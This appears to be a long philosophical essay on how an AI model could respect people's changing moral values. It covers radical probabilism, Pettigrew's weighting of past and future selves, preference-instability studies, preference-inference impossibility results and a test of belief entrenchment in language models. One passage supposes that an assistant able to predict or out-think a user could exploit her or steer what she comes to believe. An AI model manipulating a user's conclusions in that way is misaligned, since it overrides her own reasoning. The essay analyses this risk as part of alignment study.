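Demski's second restriction is *convergence*. A person may change her mind many times, but her credence in a claim must eventually settle down. Perfect conditionalization doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a coin is fair, but someone considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one-third of the time or two-thirds of the time. She starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. Every head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis and every tail halves them, so her credences depend only on how many more heads than tails she has seen. With a fair coin, that difference keeps returning to zero. Whenever it does, both credences return to 0.5 and the next toss moves them to 1/3 and 2/3, so they never settle.

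A bookie can buy tickets from her whenever her credence is low and sell them back whenever it is high. This isn't strictly a Dutch book, because he takes a small risk that she will stop changing her mind while he still holds a ticket. Logical induction still counts it against her, because he can repeat the trick without limit.

She might reply that she is certain the coin isn't fair, and that she expects her credence to settle in any world she considers possible. She could also add the hypothesis that it is fair, or allow for every possible bias. Then a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on will make her credence swing again. Demski doubts that she can list enough hypotheses, because the world is too big for anyone to model completely. Two players of rock-paper-scissors, for instance, can't both predict each other perfectly. A sensible person would notice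 that her credence always swings back and begin to take each toss less seriously, even before she thought of a better hypothesis. She can't do this by conditionalization alone.

This is a good argument that a fixed rule can serve a person badly, but convergence is a weak constraint on someone like Ana. It concerns the long run, so no finite number of changes can violate it. She could give up fish every January and go back to it every June until she died without violating it. Demski's third restriction, calibration, requires that things she is 80 percent sure of turn out true about 80 percent of the time, but she would have no record to check for moral judgments.

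Logical inductors also trust their later credences, though a little less than Reflection requires. Suppose a friend has a scanner that can read Ana's credences exactly, and asks her about the claim "At ten tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 0.5." If she supposes that her credence will then be exactly 0.5, the claim is false, so on that supposition her credence in it should be 0 rather than the 0.5 that Reflection requires.

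A logical inductor gives the sensible answer. Supposing that its later credence will be exactly 0.5, it treats the claim as almost certainly false. If it supposes only that its later credence will be very close to 0.5, its answer is roughly 0.5, since it can't predict which side the credence will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, with a slightly blurred threshold. Very roughly, a logical inductor's present credence in a claim, on the supposition that its later credence will be above p, is at least about p. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe this as strong trust in its own reasoning process.

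### Sound thinking and the mind-altering pill

According to Demski, a radical probabilist trusts a *sound process of thought*, so Ana need not accept whatever she comes to think after taking a drug, even if almost any single change is permissible. Her credences today, tomorrow and the day after form a sequence, which she expects to continue as she reads and reflects. If someone gives her a mind-altering pill, that sequence ends and another begins. She has no reason to trust the new one, even if it is perfectly coherent from then on.

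When asked how this follows from the theory's axioms, Demski admitted that it doesn't. It is a sensible interpretation of the axioms, but they would equally permit a person whose idea of sound thinking is so loose that she trusts the pill. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) defends Jeffrey against the related charge that he can't treat probabilities as subjective and also call some judgments better than others. Even if that defence succeeds, an assistant still needs to know which of Ana's judgments are better, and it can't learn that from coherence.

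A logical inductor has a partial answer because it has a mathematical definition of itself. It learns to trust the credences its algorithm would produce, and it need not trust whatever its computer displays after a cosmic ray flips a bit. Ana has no such definition. She is fairly confident that she can reach better conclusions by doing philosophy, but she couldn't say precisely what counts as philosophy and what counts as interference. She also can't think in isolation, since books and arguments are part of how she thinks.

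Like the pill, switching to another person's reasoning could break the sequence. Two people can both be fully coherent and have no reason to trust each other's opinions. If Ana reasons for three days and her neighbour Ben's thinking then replaces hers, the combined sequence may be unacceptable to her even though neither of them reasoned badly. The same applies to an assistant that finishes her moral thinking for her. However well it reasons, its conclusion isn't automatically a continuation of hers. She may have good grounds to trust it, but she needs them before she defers to it.

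A radical probabilist can expect her way of weighing suffering to improve without knowing how, and can trust the improvement because of how she will reach it. This is an advantage over a discount that measures every later judgment by Ana's present conditional credences. Ana's year among vegetarians could be a trustworthy way to reach such an improvement. But whether it is depends on what counts as sound thinking, which is left undefined, and people who disagree about the year will disagree about that too.

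### Doesn't every AI follow a fixed rule?

Demski considers an obvious objection. Something in the brain or machine produces each change of credence, whether or not the reasoner knows what it is. An AI certainly runs some formula, and a formula is predictable. If the AI can predict its own responses, it has a plan after all, and the betting argument requires that plan to be rigid.

The reply is that one can have a formula without knowing its results. The quickest way to find out what a program will conclude after a billion steps may be to run all billion of them, and a reasoner may likewise have no faster way to learn its own conclusions than to do the thinking. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is a completely explicit example. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders and looks for prices at which they can't profit, yet it can't look up today the prices it will set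 in a year. Its credences change according to a rule, without a list drawn up beforehand of what to think in response to each piece of evidence.

This answers the objection to Jeffrey, but accepting it means accepting much of the fixed-rule view. Yudkowsky claimed only that the results of people's rule are latent in it, not that people can foresee them. A logical inductor's later credences are similarly latent in its program, given the theorems it will receive. For a machine, then, the two views are compatible, because its program stays the same while its judgments about what supports what keep changing. Neither the machine nor anyone with the same or less computing power can work out these revisions in advance, but a much faster computer could.

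People differ from a logical inductor in ways that support the open-rule view. The inductor has a definite source of new theorems, and its definition specifies what counts as running the program correctly. Ana's conclusions depend on which books she opens and whom she meets, and a complete description of her brain would include its response to the drug. An AI that had copied her brain could run the copy, but it would first have to choose what the copy reads and how long it thinks, because the copied program doesn't specify either.

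Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical. It wastes computing power, most of its guarantees apply only in the very long run, and it doesn't decide what to think about. The choice of what to think about mattered most in Ana's week of thought, which she might easily have spent on something other than how much suffering counts.

### When the AI can predict the change

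Suppose the assistant computes faster than Ana. In January, it predicts that if she learns that fish suffer, she will be at 0.8 after a week of thinking. Ana has no idea what she would conclude, but she now follows a rule that the assistant can predict.

Ana's assistant could win money from her without showing that she is irrational, as could any bookie who knows more than she does. A logical inductor protects itself by simulating the traders it faces. Ana can't do this with her assistant, which may be able to simulate her. The theory doesn't guarantee that a reasoner will be safe from a trader that can out-think it, so Ana's protection has to come from the assistant's aims or from people who supervise it.

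A friendly assistant would still have to decide whether to stop buying fish in January. Its prediction of what Ana would conclude after a week of thinking is a reason to stop only if that thinking would be sound by her standards, and nobody has managed to specify them.

Telling her the prediction doesn't remove the difficulty. She may give up fish because the assistant said she would, without asking herself how much suffering counts, or she may resent the prediction and hold her current view more firmly. Either way, she no longer goes through the week of thinking that the assistant predicted. It could try to allow for her reaction, but then it has to predict how she will respond to a statement about her own response, much like the claim the friend with the scanner made to her. Often some prediction will come true even after she hears it, but there may be several such predictions, and by picking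 one the assistant would be choosing what she comes to think.

The assistant does better to give her the considerations it expects to move her, such as the dog and the cod, and let her weigh them. She can then object to a step in the argument, which she can't do with a bare figure of 0.8. This takes longer, and the assistant still influences her by choosing what to mention first.

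## The view that changed values are new values

If Ana can weigh the dog and the cod badly, there must be something she is trying to get right. The fixed-rule and open-rule views both assume this, but the successive-values view denies it for at least some changes of mind. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes a woman who wanted for years to play in a band but no longer cares about the emotional side of life and now wants to study particle physics. Her values have changed, but she need not have discovered anything about music. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) remark in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that once people's preferences change like this, it is unclear what aligning an AI with them would mean.

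Some apparent changes of value leave a person's underlying values the same. Pettigrew's brother loathed broccoli. When told he might learn to like it, he asked why he would want to, since he would then eat it and he hated it. The joke works because he would value pleasant food throughout, and only which foods he found pleasant would change. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), consider whether every change of preference might be like this, with people learning more about the world while their fundamental preferences stay the same. They conclude that fundamental preferences do sometimes change. If Ana's year among vegetarians changed one of her fundamental preferences, arguments about how to revise beliefs may not apply to that change.

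### Reflection for desires

Reflection has a counterpart for desires. Let D₁(A) be how much a person now wants A to be true, and D₂(A) how much she will want it later. Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection* (2008), states the principle as

D₁(A given D₂(A) = x) = x

Suppose someone knows that tomorrow she will learn something that makes her desperate to visit Hamilton next weekend. She should already want to go.

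Schwarz sketches how this follows from Reflection for belief. Suppose Ana knows that responding rationally to evidence will bring her desire to give up fish to degree x by next week. She lists every finding that would have this effect. She knows she will learn one of them, so next week she will be certain that something on the list is true, and by Reflection she should be certain of that today. Her present desire to give up fish, given any finding on the list, is x, so it should be x now.

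The derivation assumes that Ana's desire after learning a finding will equal her present desire given that finding. This assumption is safe if the evidence changes what she wants only by changing what she believes. If the year among vegetarians makes her care more about suffering, the two desires will differ and the derivation fails. Schwarz limits the principle to changes that come from relevant evidence, so a person who foresees a change of taste doesn't violate it.

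The philosopher Frank Arntzenius used a different version in 2008, in which a person's present desire for A should equal the average of the desires she expects to have later. Schwarz found a counterexample that involves no change of taste. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. If she buys it, she has a 50 percent chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01 percent chance. She sensibly buys the ticket. Later she forgets what she did, and then learns whether she won. Either way, she will hope she didn't buy it. If she won, she would then be $1,000 up instead of $999, and if she lost, she would have saved a dollar.

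While Mary is confident that she will buy the ticket, she expects to value not having bought it at about $500. Today she values not buying it at about 10 cents. She has made no mistake, yet she violates the averaged principle. She would violate even a weaker principle that only ruled out preferring to buy when she is certain that she will later prefer not to have bought. In a later post, *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz defends a principle about which option is more worth choosing, rather than which one a person would be gladder to learn she had chosen. That principle also holds the person's basic desires fixed while her information varies.

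### Paying to switch and switch back

A betting argument might still show that a person's basic desires ought to stay the same. Suppose an aunt has left Ana $500 to give away at the end of the year. It will go to a fish-welfare charity unless Ana redirects it, and each change costs $5. In January she would rather help retired fishermen, so she redirects the money. In December, after her year among vegetarians, she prefers the fish-welfare charity and changes it back. The money goes where it would have gone anyway, and she is $10 poorer. Economists and philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

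If Ana foresees the change, she can keep her $10 by not redirecting the money in January, since she would only send it back in December. She might instead pay a lawyer to make January's choice irreversible, but then she is trying to overrule her December self, with whom she disagrees, rather than protect herself from confusion.

Christensen's comparison with two people who disagree fits this case better than it fits Lewis's bets. If Ana and Ben were joint trustees, they could run up the same fees without either being incoherent. Skyrms's reply that the conflict is within one person at one time doesn't apply here, because in January Ana prefers the fishermen and only predicts that she will come to prefer the fish. She can predict this change without planning or endorsing it. If she thought her December preference would be wiser, she would have a reason to adopt it now, but then she would be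 treating it as a better-informed opinion.

Pettigrew gives another reason to doubt that the loss reveals a fault. Someone with a ticket to *In the Heights* prefers *Hamilton* in the morning, so she pays to exchange it. In the afternoon she prefers *In the Heights* and pays to change back. She would have saved her money if she had preferred *In the Heights* all day. But if nobody had offered her the second exchange, preferring *In the Heights* all day would have left her with the show that her actual morning self liked less. No alternative set of preferences does better in every situation she might face.

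Incoherent credences don't always do worse than coherent ones either. But for any incoherent set, some coherent set does better on average across all the bets a person might face, however the world turns out. Calculating that average requires a fixed measure of how well each bet went. When a person's preferences change, the earlier and later preferences give different measures, and nobody has shown why either should prevail. The money pump shows only that Ana's January and December preferences conflict, which was already clear.

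### A bet that nobody can settle

Moral judgments might still be more like credences than like a taste in musicals. Ana's credence that eating fish is wrong was 0.34, and if that is a genuine credence, David Lewis's betting argument should apply to it. But a bet needs an event by which both sides can tell who won, and people who disagree about the ethics of eating fish will usually also disagree about who is competent to judge it.

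They could still appoint a judge. If a panel of philosophers decides, Ana is betting on what the panel will say. If she decides herself in ten years, she is betting on what she will think then, and someone could win the bet by giving her a drug that changes her mind.

Lewis's bets could be settled without a verdict on whether eating fish is wrong, since Ana buys back the ticket she sold. But if the ticket can never pay out, she has no reason to trade at his prices. Even someone who is certain that eating fish is wrong shouldn't pay 99 cents for such a ticket.

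A person's moral credences can guide her choices without any bets. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, discusses a popular proposal to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. Suppose a lottery winner has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that values a donation to a malaria charity at 1,000 and a gift to her family at 10. She has a credence of 0.6 in another theory, which values them at 40 and 60. The donation has an expected value of 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 and the gift has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40, so on this proposal she should give to the charity.

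We can build a version of Lewis's argument from such choices without anyone having to settle whether eating fish is wrong. Suppose that giving up fish would lose Ana 7 units of enjoyment, and that eating it, if it is wrong, is as bad as losing 10. Her present credence that it is wrong, given the study's finding, is 0.6, so her expected loss from eating fish in that case is 6, and she thinks she should go on eating it. If she plans to respond to the finding with a credence of 0.8, she will put the expected loss at 8 and give fish up. By her present judgment, following that plan after the finding would make her 1 unit worse off.

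The argument needs a common scale for enjoyment and moral wrong, which Makins explains is hard to get. The Ten Commandments don't include numbers for how wrong each act is, and two theories that do assign numbers may not use the same unit. Makins proposes asking how much Ana would want to give up fish if a given theory were true. Her answer can change from year to year. So the argument shows that her plans should agree with what she cares about now, but it doesn't show whether she should keep caring about it.

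### Earlier and later selves

The most famous argument for treating changed values as new values is Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman, which Pettigrew retells. A young socialist will inherit large estates, and he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife can cancel the document. He has watched other young socialists grow conservative, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it, and years later he does ask.

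Parfit thought she should refuse. This is puzzling, because a person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it. On Parfit's account, the older man is, in a way that matters ethically, no longer the person she made the promise to, so he can't release her from it, just as a son can't release his father from a promise to his mother.

The story is less decisive than it looks. Suppose instead that the young nobleman is a conservative who makes his wife promise never to let the peasants have the land. At fifty he becomes a socialist and begs her to break it. Many people who want her to refuse the older man in Parfit's version would want her to agree in this one, though his values have changed just as much. Their reaction to the original story may come partly from sympathy with the peasants.

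L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) offers cases in which neither set of values is so obviously better. Becoming a parent can change what a person most cares about, and Paul argues that nobody can know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them. A defender of the fixed-rule view can count the experience as another input to the rule. But a woman who has a child may be glad she did, and she might have been equally glad if she had stayed childless. Either way, she would have had experiences she would otherwise have missed, and it isn't clear that she would have been mistaken about anything in either case.

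Cases like this also make later approval a poor test of whether a change was legitimate. Governments and companies sometimes steer people by changing how they present a choice. A common defence of these nudges is that people approve of the result. Pettigrew discusses a worry that Paul raised with Cass Sunstein, that a person may approve only because the nudge changed her values. The same worry applies to AI. Kanwal and Tran propose, as one of their conditions on an AI's conduct, that a person looking back with her final preferences should not find too much to regret. This condition would protect Ana from purchases she will be sorry about, but on its own it would also permit a drug that made her grateful for having taken it.

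### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew proposes that someone who faces such a choice should act as a group would, with her past, present and possible future selves as its members. Ana could instead defer to her preferences about her own preferences, as Yudkowsky does when he appeals to the people we wish we were. But these preferences change too, and Pettigrew sees no reason why they should always take priority. If Ana loves salmon and wishes she didn't, she could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

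The group has to pool its members' values, though not their credences. If one person decides for the others by listening to what they believe and then acting on her own revised credences, they may think she judged badly, but she hasn't been unfair to them, because they were all after the truth. If she listens to what they value and then acts on her own values, they have a real complaint. This seems to be the best argument for the successive-values view. Ana's earlier beliefs were also aimed at the truth, so she loses nothing when better-informed ones replace them, but a change in her values may sacrifice everything she used to value.

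Pettigrew's rule is to take a weighted average:

value of an option = the sum, over all selves, of (weight of the self × value that self gives the outcome)

His main example is a woman choosing between careers as a police officer and a conservation officer. She doesn't much like the conformity of police work, but studies of recruits suggest that the job would make her value it. With Pettigrew's numbers, and one self for each period of her life, the values are:

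| | Past self | Present self | Future self in that job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Conservation work scores 6 whatever the weights are. If w is the weight of the future police officer, police work scores

(1 − w) × 2 + w × 18 = 2 + 16w

which is more than 6 only if w is greater than 1/4. With equal weights of 1/3, police work wins by about 7.3 to 6. If she gives the future police officer a weight of only 0.2, it scores 5.2 and she should choose conservation.

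The weights depend on how closely the selves are connected. Following Parfit, Pettigrew lets a person give more weight to selves who share more of her memories, beliefs and experiences. Past selves can also gain some weight through sacrifices from which she now benefits. A future self gets less weight the further its values are from her present ones, at least on the outcomes that are at stake. Suppose a man is deciding whether to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that once he retires he will want his children to have it. If his retired self's wishes counted in proportion to their strength, they would always prevail if they were strong enough. On Pettigrew's account, the more strongly his retired self wants the children to have the money, the further that self's values are from his present ones, and the less weight it gets.

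### Trouble with the weights

The 18 in the table is suspect because a scale of value has no natural unit. If we halve all the future police officer's numbers, she will still make the same choices, but her 18 becomes a 9, and the weight she needs to prevail rises from 1/4 to 4/7. The average has no definite value unless the values of different selves are put on one scale, and Pettigrew spends a chapter on ways to do this.

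The result can also depend on how finely the person describes the outcomes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, staying childless has a value of 1. Adopting a child has a value of 2 if the outcome is just "becoming a parent", but 0 if the description distinguishes an introverted child from an extroverted one. This gap depends on the odd assumption that the would-be parent thinks an introvert is as likely as not, even if she supposes that later evidence will make her certain the child is an extrovert. Pettigrew argues that the problem is still widespread, and recommends describing outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not affect the person's values.

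Equal weights have a worse consequence. Suppose a woman lives in an oppressive society. She can campaign to make it a little better, which her past, present and future selves would all value at 4. Or she can teach herself to approve of the oppression, which her past and present selves value at 2 and her future self would value at 12. The second option has the higher average, 16/3 compared with 4. Pettigrew calls it intolerable to prefer this option. Giving less weight to distant values helps, and one could also give no weight to values that nobody may permissibly hold. But someone would have to decide which values those are on other grounds, because averaging can't identify them.

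Equal weights would also require a person to care as much about what she wanted twenty years ago as about what she wants now, and she may not recognise the resulting preferences as her own. If she gives her present self more weight instead, the weights shift as she ages and change her preferences, so she may again pay to switch and then to switch back. Pettigrew accepts this because he has argued that such losses don't show irrationality.

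The most serious problem for an AI deciding which changes in Ana to respect may be that the distance between two selves doesn't show what caused the change. The method gives a good deal of weight to her drugged self if the drug shifts her values slightly, but little to the self she becomes if an honest argument transforms her outlook. It needs a separate account of which changes are legitimate, and the successive-values view has no obvious way to supply one.

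### A rigid rule for desires

Richard Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) proposes a formal theory in which desires behave more like beliefs. It extends Jeffrey's treatment of uncertain evidence to changes of preference. A person reaches new preferences by judgment, rather than simply deriving them from fixed basic desires and new information, and the theory then specifies what else has to change.

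A simplified case shows how a rule of this kind could work. Suppose that Ana values a dinner that caused suffering at −2 and a harmless one at 0, and that the taste of salmon adds 3 to either. Her credence that fish suffer is 0.4, so the value of a salmon dinner is

0.4 × (−2 + 3) + 0.6 × (0 + 3) = 2.2

A mushroom pie is worth 1, so she eats the salmon. After her year among vegetarians, she values a dinner that caused suffering at −8. Nothing else has changed. The salmon is now worth

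0.4 × (−8 + 3) + 0.6 × (0 + 3) = −0.2

and she should choose the pie. The rigid part is the 3 points for taste, which she adds whether or not the fish suffered, and which stays the same when her view of suffering changes. Here too rigidity can fail. If the thought of a suffering fish now spoils the flavour, the 3 no longer holds.

On this approach, Ana's later values follow from her old values and one change of mind, so they are not simply a new set that has replaced the old one. She can also be wrong about what follows. If she came to hate suffering but still ranked the salmon above the pie, she would be making a mistake that an assistant could point out. But the rule takes the −8 as given, just as Jeffrey's rule takes a new credence as given. It doesn't determine whether Ana was right to arrive at −8 or whether a drug could have taken her there. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff,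 2011) criticises Bradley's model on other grounds, including that it is unrealistic and leaves out an important way in which preferences change.

### Facts or attitudes

Whether Ana's −8 could be a mistake depends partly on what moral judgments are. Some philosophers think they state facts, so "eating fish is wrong" is true or false regardless of how anyone feels about it. Others think they express attitudes, such as disapproval, which aren't true or false in this way.

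If Ana's values state facts, we can treat them as opinions about what is good, and the theory of belief applies to them in full. Pettigrew illustrates this with Effie, who is twenty and may join the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. She expects that by thirty she will be 90 percent confident in one of these two figures, and will value it at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. These average to 5, as the martingale property requires.

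Many people think David Lewis proved that desires can't track beliefs about goodness in this way if Bayesian decision theory is right. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Lewis's proof relied on a condition inconsistent with the version of the theory he used. The paper also refutes any account on which things are either good or not good, with no degrees in between. The idea that desires are beliefs about the good therefore remains open, at least in its subtler forms.

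Pettigrew rejects it for a different reason: it requires too many facts. Most people accept that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. It is much harder to believe there is a fact about whether a life among books is better than a life in the countryside, and by exactly how much. Pettigrew describes a man who now ranks health charities above educational ones and knows he will reverse the ranking by the time he retires, as his relatives did. He thinks both rankings and the shift between them are reasonable. If the man's values were beliefs that obeyed Reflection, he ought to switch today, but few people would think he has to. A believer in moral facts can answer that the man should treat his older self like a colleague who has reached a different verdict on the same evidence, and move towards that verdict only as far as he thinks it reliable.

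If moral judgments express attitudes, the successive-values view is the natural one, since there is nothing that Ana's later attitude could estimate better than her earlier one did. She can still say that she used to be wrong about fish, but in saying so she expresses her present disapproval of anyone eating them, including her past self. After the drug, she would say that she used to be wrong with the same conviction. To explain why the drug doesn't count, she has to appeal to another attitude, her disapproval of being drugged into her opinions, and she can do that only if the drug hasn't changed that attitude too.

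Someone who believes in moral facts can say more simply that the drug has no connection with the truth about fish. This explains what went wrong better, but it helps little in practice, because nobody has an instrument that detects moral truth. An assistant would still have to judge Ana's changes of mind by how she came to them.

One answer doesn't have to cover everything that changed during her year among vegetarians, either. Whether fish feel pain is a question of fact on either view, and her new fondness for lentils is a taste, not an opinion. The philosophers disagree about changes that are neither factual beliefs nor tastes, above all in how much she thinks a fish's pain should count against eating it.

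## Whether people have a stable rule that could be learned

An assistant can learn how much Ana thinks a fish's pain should count only if her answer, or the way she changes it, is stable. Some of the most direct evidence on whether people are stable in either way comes from studies of kidney allocation, though those studies lasted only a week or two.

### Changed answers and changed models

In each session, Keswani and colleagues asked participants to choose between the patients in 60 pairs. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the features reordered so that people would be less likely to remember the pairs. Participants who finished all five sessions took about eight days.

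The changes, which affected 6 to 20 percent of answers, were partly systematic. People changed their answers more often when they found a pair difficult and when they weighed many features at once. They also did so slightly more often when they took longer to answer, which one would not expect if they were simply rushing.

People can change their answers without changing the rule they use to decide. Suppose someone choosing which patient should get a kidney gives one point for each year of life gained and five points for each child the patient has. A patient who would gain 20 years and has no children scores 20, and so does a patient who would gain 10 years and has two children. She may choose the childless patient on Monday and the parent on Thursday while her points stay the same. Keswani and colleagues call this *response instability*. If by the following week she gives eight points for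 each child, the parent wins by 26 to 20, and her answers to many other pairs shift toward patients with more children. This is *model instability*. Response instability can occur under a stable rule, so only model instability is evidence that the rule is changing.

Keswani and colleagues measured model instability by fitting a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices for the same 10,000 random pairs and counted how often the predictions matched, correcting for chance matches. The predictions matched less often the more time had passed between the sessions. The effect was clear but small, with a correlation of −0.12.

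Two models of the same person would disagree somewhat even if she never changed, because 60 choices aren't enough to determine a model exactly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) estimated the size of this effect in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, an earlier and smaller project that analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another over up to ten sessions. They simulated a person who always followed one rule and fitted models to her choices in the same way. The table gives the average percentage of pairs on which two models agreed.

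| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same simulated person, different sessions | 88 | 89 |
| Same real person, different sessions | 81 | 80 |
| Different real people | 75 | 73 |

People agreed with themselves only about six points more than they agreed with strangers. But even the simulated person, who never changed, had a self-agreement score of only 88 or 89, so the fitting could account for more than half of the real people's disagreement with themselves.

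Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap of seven to nine points as evidence that people changed how they decided. That may not follow, because the simulated person never wavered. A real person with fixed weights who chose at random in close cases would also fall short of 88, and Boerstler and colleagues did find that people wavered most when their own weights put the two patients close together. People's answers were over 99 percent stable on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and about 85 to 90 percent stable on pairs that divided people. The decline over time that Keswani and colleagues found is harder to explain by random choice, which should reduce agreement as much after two days as after eight.

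Keswani and colleagues also split the 404 participants at the median on how stable their answers were and how stable their models were. The two usually went together, with 147 people in the steadier half on both and 153 in the less steady half on both. Another 55 gave less steady answers although their models stayed relatively stable, so they may have had a settled way of deciding and wavered over close calls. The last 49 gave steadier answers while their models shifted more.

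The people whose answers were steady relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should go by their earlier choices, or working out what they really thought, in which case it should go by their later ones. Keswani and colleagues say that a record of choices can't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out people's reasons.

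Unsteady people were also harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unsteady on both measures than for those steady on both. The difference was 5 points with GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's choices together, though its predictions were less accurate for everybody. For the unsteady group, networks trained on a single session mostly became less accurate as the person made more choices.

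Some of the answers may not have expressed a judgment at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that many of them had no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many ratings of AI outputs don't express real opinions either. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. If Ana has never thought about who should get a kidney, she may make up her answer on Monday on the spot, and in that case a different answer on Thursday wouldn't mean her values had changed.

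### A model of choices is not a revision rule

Even a perfectly stable model of someone's choices about which patient should get a kidney wouldn't be a rule for revising those choices. It would predict which patient they choose now, but not how evidence or argument would change their choices.

Two participants with identical models could differ as Ana and Ben did over fish. Suppose both count heavy drinking against a patient, one because they worry about wasting the kidney and the other because they think drinkers brought their illness on themselves. If both then learn that heavy drinkers do just as well after a transplant as anyone else, the first will stop counting drinking and the second won't.

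A participant who read about transplants between sessions might change her model of how to allocate kidneys by applying the same revision rule she has always had. Model instability therefore means that a person's way of allocating kidneys changed, but it isn't direct evidence against the fixed-rule view. To test that view, researchers would need to give people evidence and arguments and observe how they respond.

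### Wants and errors

Ana's salmon receipts fit several different values, and watching people respond still wouldn't show which one she holds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that knowing how a person behaves in every situation would not reveal what that person wants.

They describe a person with two functions. Her *reward function* R gives a number for how much she wants to take each action in each situation. Her *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour π is the result:

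π = p(R)

An observer sees only behaviour, π, and has to infer both the reward function, R, and the planner, p, that turns R into π. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore R and produce π regardless.

Less artificial planners cause the same trouble. Suppose Ana buys salmon whenever she goes to the shop and mushroom pie whenever she orders online. Here are two explanations:

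| What Ana wants | How she errs | In the shop | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give up fish | She gives in when she sees the salmon | Salmon | Pie |
| To eat fish | A photograph of a trawler on the website puts her off | Salmon | Pie |

The assistant should order the pie if she wants to give up fish, but if she wants to eat it, the assistant should order the salmon and perhaps hide the photograph. Both explanations predict every purchase. A third is that she makes no mistakes and wants salmon from shops and pie from websites.

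The result also covers changes over time, because a person's "situation" can include everything that has happened to her so far. Suppose Ana gives up fish after her year among vegetarians. On the fixed-rule view, she never wanted to cause suffering and has become better at acting on this. On the successive-values view, she used to want salmon and now wants something else. With a suitable planner, either account fits everything she has done and will ever do.

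When several explanations fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they find that preferring simplicity favours the wrong explanations. "Ana wants exactly what she does and never errs" takes barely more code than her behaviour alone, and so does "Ana wants nothing and behaves this way anyway". They argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify which biases she has, when they operate and how strong they are. They prove that for any explanation, another of about the same length fits the same behaviour but has Ana wanting the opposite of what the first claims and planning as badly as she can.

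An observer therefore needs what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that can't be inferred from behaviour. A common one is that people usually choose what they want more, with random slips. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if an assumption of this kind describes exactly how someone plans, her behaviour determines her reward function except for a term that depends on the situations she passes through. That is a large improvement on being unable to rule out any reward function. But people's mistakes aren't random. If Ana gives in every time she sees the salmon, an assistant that assumes random slips will conclude that she wants salmon when she is in a shop.

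The assistant could also ask Ana which purchases she regrets. This is probably the most natural way to break the tie, but it assumes that her regrets are a more reliable guide to her values than her shopping. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may love him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence.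 With a human Alice, we would first have to find out what the relevant parts of her brain represent.

A similar look inside Ana might show that the thought of suffering fish affected her order, but it wouldn't show whether that thought was one of her values or interfered with them.

People can judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Designers could try to give an AI the same assumptions. The AI would then learn Ana's values partly from Ana and partly from its designers' view of what counts as a mistake.

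### When a language model does the revising

Instead of waiting years for people to think things through, designers could have a language model work out where people's thinking would lead, as Yudkowsky's extrapolation requires. The result would then depend on how well the model reasons.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, devised a test for this. If a reasoner's credences have the martingale property, nobody can predict from its opening opinion alone which way it will move. He and colleagues took a model's opinion at the start of its reasoning and after further steps, on many questions, and fitted a line:

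change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive score means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. Suppose a model starts at 0.8 on one claim and 0.3 on another. With a score of 0.1, each step of reasoning widens the gap between them by about 0.05 on average.

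The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from forecasting sites, reviews of scientific papers, and an online forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Each model reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, under three sets of instructions. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated how likely the claim looked after each step.

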